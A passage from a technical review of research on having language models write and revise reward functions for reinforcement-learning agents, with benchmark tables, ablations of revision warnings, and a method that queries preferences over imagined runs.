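| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| The same, with a ball in the way | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
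| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maze with a hidden key | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Arm with two joints | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| Arm with seven joints | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

Revision helped most in the larger key-and-door grid and the corridor. In the lava and four-room tasks, the agents did best with no added rewards.

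One of the failed programs made the opposite mistake to the one in the grid where turning has no penalty. It gave 0.02 for every forward step, so 50 steps earned a full point. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. The first warning is meant to catch such cases.

The same warning also produced false alarms. An agent that earned 0.3 for picking up a key and 0.3 for opening a door, but had not yet learned to find the goal, would trigger it even though the rewards were working as intended. When the researchers removed the warning, success in the corridor rose from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs per condition. The problem was worse in simulated running and hopping. Those tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, the warning appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing useful rewards. A test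 based on whether the return was falling or flat stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement.

The large gains in the table may not be due to the warnings, because the revision prompt also contained a general list of common mistakes that the first prompt lacked. With that list and the trial results but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% in the larger key-and-door grid and 70.7% in the corridor. With only the trial results, it was 68.6% in the grid and 11.5% in the corridor.

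In a stricter comparison, the first prompt also contained the list and a full description of the programming interface. Across three language models and two tasks, revision changed the success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically reliable. A rival method tested two programs, selected one by its success rate and return, and tested two revisions that the language model wrote from the results, without warnings. The final agent trained on the best program. On average, this method did at least as well with the same number of training episodes. Telling the language model about common mistakes at the start and testing several programs may therefore provide most of the benefit.

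This approach needs an automatic test of success, so the designer must already have a task measure. It also needs the environment to provide useful facts, such as what the agent is carrying. All the agents learned with PPO, and Booth and colleagues' results suggest that the same programs might rank differently under another algorithm.

### Asking about imagined runs

The methods above involve training agents or planning in a model of the world, which can be slow, and training a real robot on a bad rule can be dangerous. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) describes a way to write a reward rule without running an agent.

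Their method first has two copies of a language model discuss the task, one playing a person with a stake in the outcome and the other a facilitator. They list features people might care about, keep those that the agent's observations can measure, and write a short program for each. They also estimate the lowest and highest total each feature could reach in an episode.

The method then generates hypothetical runs by picking a random total for each feature within its range. It repeatedly selects a pair whose ranking is still uncertain, and a person or a language model chooses the better run. The runs in a pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

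For the cleaning robot, the features might be the number of pieces delivered and the number covered, with weights d and c. If a person prefers three deliveries to four covered pieces, then 3d must be greater than 4c. If they prefer one delivery to one delivery plus one covered piece, c must be negative. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy all of them. The answers constrain the weights even though some imagined runs may be impossible, such as delivering four pieces and covering four when there are only four. Because the questions are about totals, they also avoid the experts' mistake of judging single moments.

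Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and traffic, with two true rewards for each. They compared each finished rule with the true reward using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. With 2,000 noisy answers based on the true reward, the method scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic task and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin task. With raw observations as features instead, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07.

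In another test, a language model that had read a plausible written description of the goals replaced the person. This version scored 0.85 and 0.89 for the two insulin rewards, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. It did only slightly better than the direct method for one of the traffic rewards (0.95 against 0.94) and worse for the other.

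More detailed descriptions did not solve the problem. For the first pandemic reward, the method scored 0.32 even when the description came from a language model that had seen the true reward's code. It scored 0.73 when the answers came from the true reward, which suggests that the features were adequate and that the language model's answers caused the low score.

The scores based on the true reward may be too high. To answer questions about imagined runs, the researchers had to translate the true reward into the new features. They fitted this translation to the same 500 real runs they later used for scoring. The experiments with written descriptions and a language model's answers do not have this problem.

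A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not train any agents on the finished rules. The 500 runs came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward, so they probably include few of the exploits that an agent trained on the new rule would find. For the cleaning robot, the sensor rule had a perfect coefficient until the comparison included a run in which the robot covered the dirt. A rule written without running an agent would still need to be tested by training an agent on it before anyone relied on it.
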